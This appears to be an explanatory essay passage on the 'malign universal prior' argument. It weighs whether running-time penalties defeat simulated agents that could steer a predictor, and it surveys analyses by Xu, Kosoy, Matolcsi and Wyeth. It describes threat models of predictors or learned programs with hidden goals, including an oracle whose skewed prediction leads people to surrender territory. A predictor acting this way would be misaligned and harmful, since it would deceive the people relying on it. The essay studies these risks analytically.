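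A penalty on total running time doesn't ensure that every part of a program is fast. Xu cites an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger about programs that search for a neural network and then use it. Suppose that finding a network that answers in ten seconds takes 100 seconds, while finding one that answers in one second takes 1,000. If the program needs only one answer, it finishes much sooner with the slower network. That network has nine seconds more than the task requires, which it could use to pursue other goals. A prior that favors fast programs could therefore favor one that contains an agent with goals of its own, even if the prior excluded evolved agents.

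### Computation as a cost to the agents

The universal prior doesn't depend on running time, but running time matters to the agents because they could use their computers for something else they value. They might have to simulate a great many universes to find out who uses the prior and for what. In return, they would get some influence over decisions elsewhere. Xu raises the possibility that they would decide this influence wasn't worth the computation.

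Xu replies that agents could do much of the computation once and reuse it for many universes they hope to influence. A civilization in a universe with abundant computing power might also find simpler universes easy to predict. The reply is weaker if important decisions depend on exact historical details, since the agents would then need a very precise simulation.

The amount of computation required affects the prior only by changing what fraction of civilizations go ahead. Even if only one suitable civilization in a million did so, the agents would lose only about 20 bits. To have much effect, the computation required would have to deter nearly every civilization in every simple universe. Xu's argument requires only one simple universe whose inhabitants are willing and able to do the work.

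Someone who uses the prior can make the agents' work harder. Xu suggests choosing the reference machine according to very precise historical data. Agents without enough computation to simulate that history would not know which machine to target, so they would lose the advantage of concentrating on machines that give their own universe a short description. This defense works only if the history is hard to simulate in every relevant universe. It could also fail if civilizations targeting different machines coordinated.

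### The penalty beside Xu's byte figures

Xu gives two rough figures that seem to make the penalty for running time look small.

| Quantity | Bytes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for 10^41 steps | 17 | 136 |
| Penalty for 10^120 steps | 50 | 399 |
| Program for a universe with agents | 10 to 1,000 | 80 to 8,000 |
| Data observed before an important decision | About 1,000,000 | About 8,000,000 |

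Xu describes the first of these, the length of the program, as a guess. Known programs for the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the smallest because agents can concentrate on reference machines that suit them. The difference between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, which is more than the penalty for 10^120 steps. To guess the size of a starting pattern that leads to life, Xu refers to a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game called HighLife.

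The million bytes are Xu's estimate of how much information someone would have observed before using the prior for an important decision. Those observations would show that the person was using the prior, that the decision was important, and which reference machine was involved. Xu concludes that any program still consistent with the observations would be at least a million bytes long. Specifying a universe with agents would take at most a thousand of those bytes, leaving the rest to specify one whose agents care about this particular decision.

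That conclusion does not follow from the size of the data. A short program can print a million bytes, and a program that computes our universe and reads a camera might do that. If the data do contain a million bytes that no short program could generate, every rival program has to include them too. Either way, the agents don't have a million extra bytes to work with. Xu acknowledges that the reasoning behind the estimate may be backwards.

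The penalty should instead be compared with the difference in bits between the agents' program and its best rival. Xu suggests that agents might care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, because the others use reference machines on which the agents' own universe is too complicated. Perhaps only one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Concentrating on these cases would let the agents give each one 10^9 to 10^12 times as much weight, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

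A saving of 40 bits would offset a run a trillion times as long. But the agents also have to divide their weight among all the decisions they still want to influence, and a trillion equally important decisions would cancel the saving. All these fractions are guesses, and an error of a few orders of magnitude in each could change the total by dozens of bits. They can show roughly how large a penalty would matter, but not which program has more weight.

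### Whether simulated agents can understand the prior

In a 2024 essay listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that simulated agents can study only approximations to the universal prior. The blogger sees two problems with this.

**The agents may learn too late which of their actions the approximation reads.** To resemble the universal prior closely, the approximation would have to run the agents' universe program among many others, so a full simulation of the people using the approximation would contain a copy of the agents' universe. That copy would run more slowly than the original, because the computer also has to calculate everything around the copy. If it ran 10^20 times more slowly, the agents would wait about three trillion years for each second of its history. By the time they saw which of their actions the approximation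 had read, they would have taken those actions long ago.

Practical approximations of the universal prior favor fast programs. People with limited computers would cut short programs that simulate whole universes, or give them very little weight. The agents in those universes would then have no influence over the approximations, even though they could understand them. They could still influence the exact prior, but they wouldn't understand it well enough to use that influence.

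Nostalgebraist concludes that the argument works only if influencing a method of prediction takes less computation than carrying it out. This may be true, but nostalgebraist had not seen anyone show it.

People who replied thought such gaps were common, since different algorithms for the same problem often take very different amounts of computation. One of them compared the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials will choose whom to trust, and where the other experts are weak, without building a copy of the government. Legg's predictor is a more exact example. After 200 alternating zeros and ones, it needs more than 10^120 steps to predict the next bit, but anyone can guess its prediction.

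The agents can make a useful guess without simulating themselves in full, which is a good answer to the problem of slowdown. For instance, they might infer that the program will print again from a place it has printed from before. But it is much harder to guess which false prediction would lead a distant civilization to make the decision the agents want. nostalgebraist notes that this would require forecasting another world over an extremely long time.

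The reply does less to solve the second problem, because understanding an approximation does not help agents whose program it stops too early.

### Reasoning about universes without running them

Stopping slow programs might not be enough if the predictor can work out what simulated agents would do. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, argues in a review of Xu's essay that the problem does not depend on the peculiarities of the universal prior. A reasoner with limited computing power can't run whole universes, but it might estimate which simple laws tend to produce intelligent life and what the resulting civilizations usually want. Kosoy calls this metacosmology.

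Kosoy gives three conditions for the problem to arise:

- The reasoner prefers simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses have to explain its own observations directly, and not just the world in general. Kosoy calls such a reasoner Cartesian.
- It is intelligent enough to work out some metacosmology.

A Cartesian reasoner needs to explain why its observations come from one particular machine rather than, for example, a random patch of water. An ordinary physical theory needs extra bits to identify the machine. The hypothesis that simulators are producing the observations needs fewer of these bits if simulators are especially interested in powerful reasoners. Kosoy thinks the problem can also affect speed priors and neural networks, because any powerful reasoner has to prefer simple explanations.

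The time penalty would then apply to the reasoning instead of the evolution of a universe. If the reasoning took 10^24 operations, about as many as a human brain performs by age 32, the penalty would be 80 bits instead of 399. Under a speed prior, a program that does this reasoning would still need bits to specify the reasoner, and these could far outnumber the bits saved by the shorter running time. But an AI system that can already reason could use the same abilities to evaluate both ordinary theories and theories about simulators, so neither would need a separate program.

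Kosoy presents this as an informal picture and leaves the formal analysis for later. Nobody has shown that metacosmology could produce estimates reliable enough to change a prediction. One person who replied found it hard to imagine believing any such argument with more than 95 percent confidence, and suggested that an AI could stop and ask for help when its motives conflicted. Kosoy answered that an AI that stopped for every small conflict would never do anything. If it tolerated some conflict, the hypotheses about simulators could still outweigh other theories, because they would explain so many bits that the others did not.

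David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes how this could happen without the universal prior. An honest, extremely intelligent oracle has to predict whether humanity's president will approve, ten years later, of a decision to fight an alien civilization or accept its territorial demands. On ordinary evidence, fighting looks better. But the oracle reasons that simulators could reproduce its observations at such important moments with little computation, without simulating the rest of humanity. There might be millions of these simulations for every real case.

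The oracle then estimates what the simulators want. If it concludes that they probably favor the aliens' values, it expects them to show the president approving of surrender and regretting war. It therefore predicts approval for surrender, and real people who rely on that prediction give up territory for no good reason.

Making slow programs less probable would not prevent this, because the oracle never runs the simulators' universe. Computation matters mainly because the simulators can run more copies of the oracle if each copy takes less of it. A million copies for every real case would give odds of a million to one, or 20 bits, in favor of being in a simulation.

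Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is to ask for the most probable observation without considering how much depends on the decision. A real decision might affect a large part of the universe, while one in a short simulation affects very little. If the oracle weighted each possibility by its importance, the real case could outweigh the simulations even if they were far more numerous. Matolcsi adds that this probably won't matter in practice in the near future, since a truthful oracle is hard to build for more ordinary reasons.

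### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth was skeptical of Christiano's argument but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth had thought that if the universal prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation, people should believe they are in one. But the prior is defined without assuming that its user is part of the universe it predicts. Under the prior, being inside a robot is therefore a surprising coincidence, even though any real predictor runs on a physical machine.

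Simulators who care only about decision-makers could explain this coincidence. The agents' program still has to specify their universe, but it may save many of the bits that the camera program uses to pick out a predictor instead of a star or a dust cloud. Wyeth could not tell whether it saves more bits than it needs to specify the agents' universe.

Wyeth's essay quotes an argument by Wei Dai about two universes with the same physical laws but different starting conditions. One contains the real predictor. In the other, a civilization builds a trillion physical copies of the predictor's world and can interfere with them. If each copy takes about as many bits to specify as the original, the copies together have a trillion times the original's weight, an advantage of 40 bits.

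A speed prior would reduce this advantage, because the civilization has to evolve and expand before it can build the copies. If its universe is 1,000 times as old by then, and the number of operations grows with the square of the age, the delay reduces the advantage by 20 bits, leaving the copies 20 bits ahead. A delay that made the universe a million times as old would cancel the advantage.

Several of the obstacles that Wyeth lists depend on computation:

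- Life has to evolve fairly quickly, because identifying a very late time may take too many bits. Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski.
- The civilization needs a great deal of accessible computing power.
- If our universe is not simple to compute, the civilization has to run many more simulations to include it.
- Several such civilizations may need to coordinate, but none of them can compute the universal prior to work out exactly what the others will do.

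Demski's point applies mainly when the program has to identify one particular simulation or a brief event, because a program can start at an enormous round number.

Wyeth also expects the agents' hypothesis to lose weight as important moments pass without interference. After considering the obstacles, Wyeth found no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument but guessed that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. The LessWrong list, last edited in February 2026, contains no essay more recent than Wyeth's.

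In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one reader suggested considering only programs below a certain length that finish within a fixed number of steps. The resulting predictor would make only a few more errors than any program within those limits. Another reader objected that such a time limit would usually also exclude the program that simulates our own universe. The predictor would then rely on whatever fast programs a huge search found, and one of these might be a capable predictor with goals of its own. The bound on errors would not rule out a few harmful predictions.

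This objection identifies a different risk, that a fast program can be untrustworthy even if nothing evolved inside it. A low enough limit on running time would still exclude evolved agents.

### When running time would decide the matter

**Under a logarithmic penalty,** running time would remove most of the evolved agents' influence if all of these conditions held:

- Some fast predictor explains the data almost as well as the universe programs do. Its extra length and loss of accuracy must together be smaller than the penalty it avoids, which is 299 bits if it takes 10^30 steps and the agents' program takes 10^120.
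- No simple universe produces capable agents much sooner. If one did so in 10^50 steps, the allowance would fall from 299 bits to 66.
- The agents do not save enough bits elsewhere, for example by concentrating on important decisions, to make up for the penalty.
- The fast predictor does not give simulators the same influence by reasoning about what they would want.

A hard limit on running time would exclude evolved agents if it applied to the whole run and allowed fewer steps than evolution needs in any universe. It would also have to allow enough steps for some program that predicts well, and that program could still have goals of its own.

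Under the universal prior, running time would matter only through the resources it required from the agents. To weaken the argument, this requirement would have to make influencing the prior impossible or unattractive for nearly every civilization in every simple universe.

If the camera program is the only serious rival to the program that simulates the agents, a logarithmic penalty on running time would determine which program gets more weight only if their running times differed by enough to outweigh the difference in their lengths.
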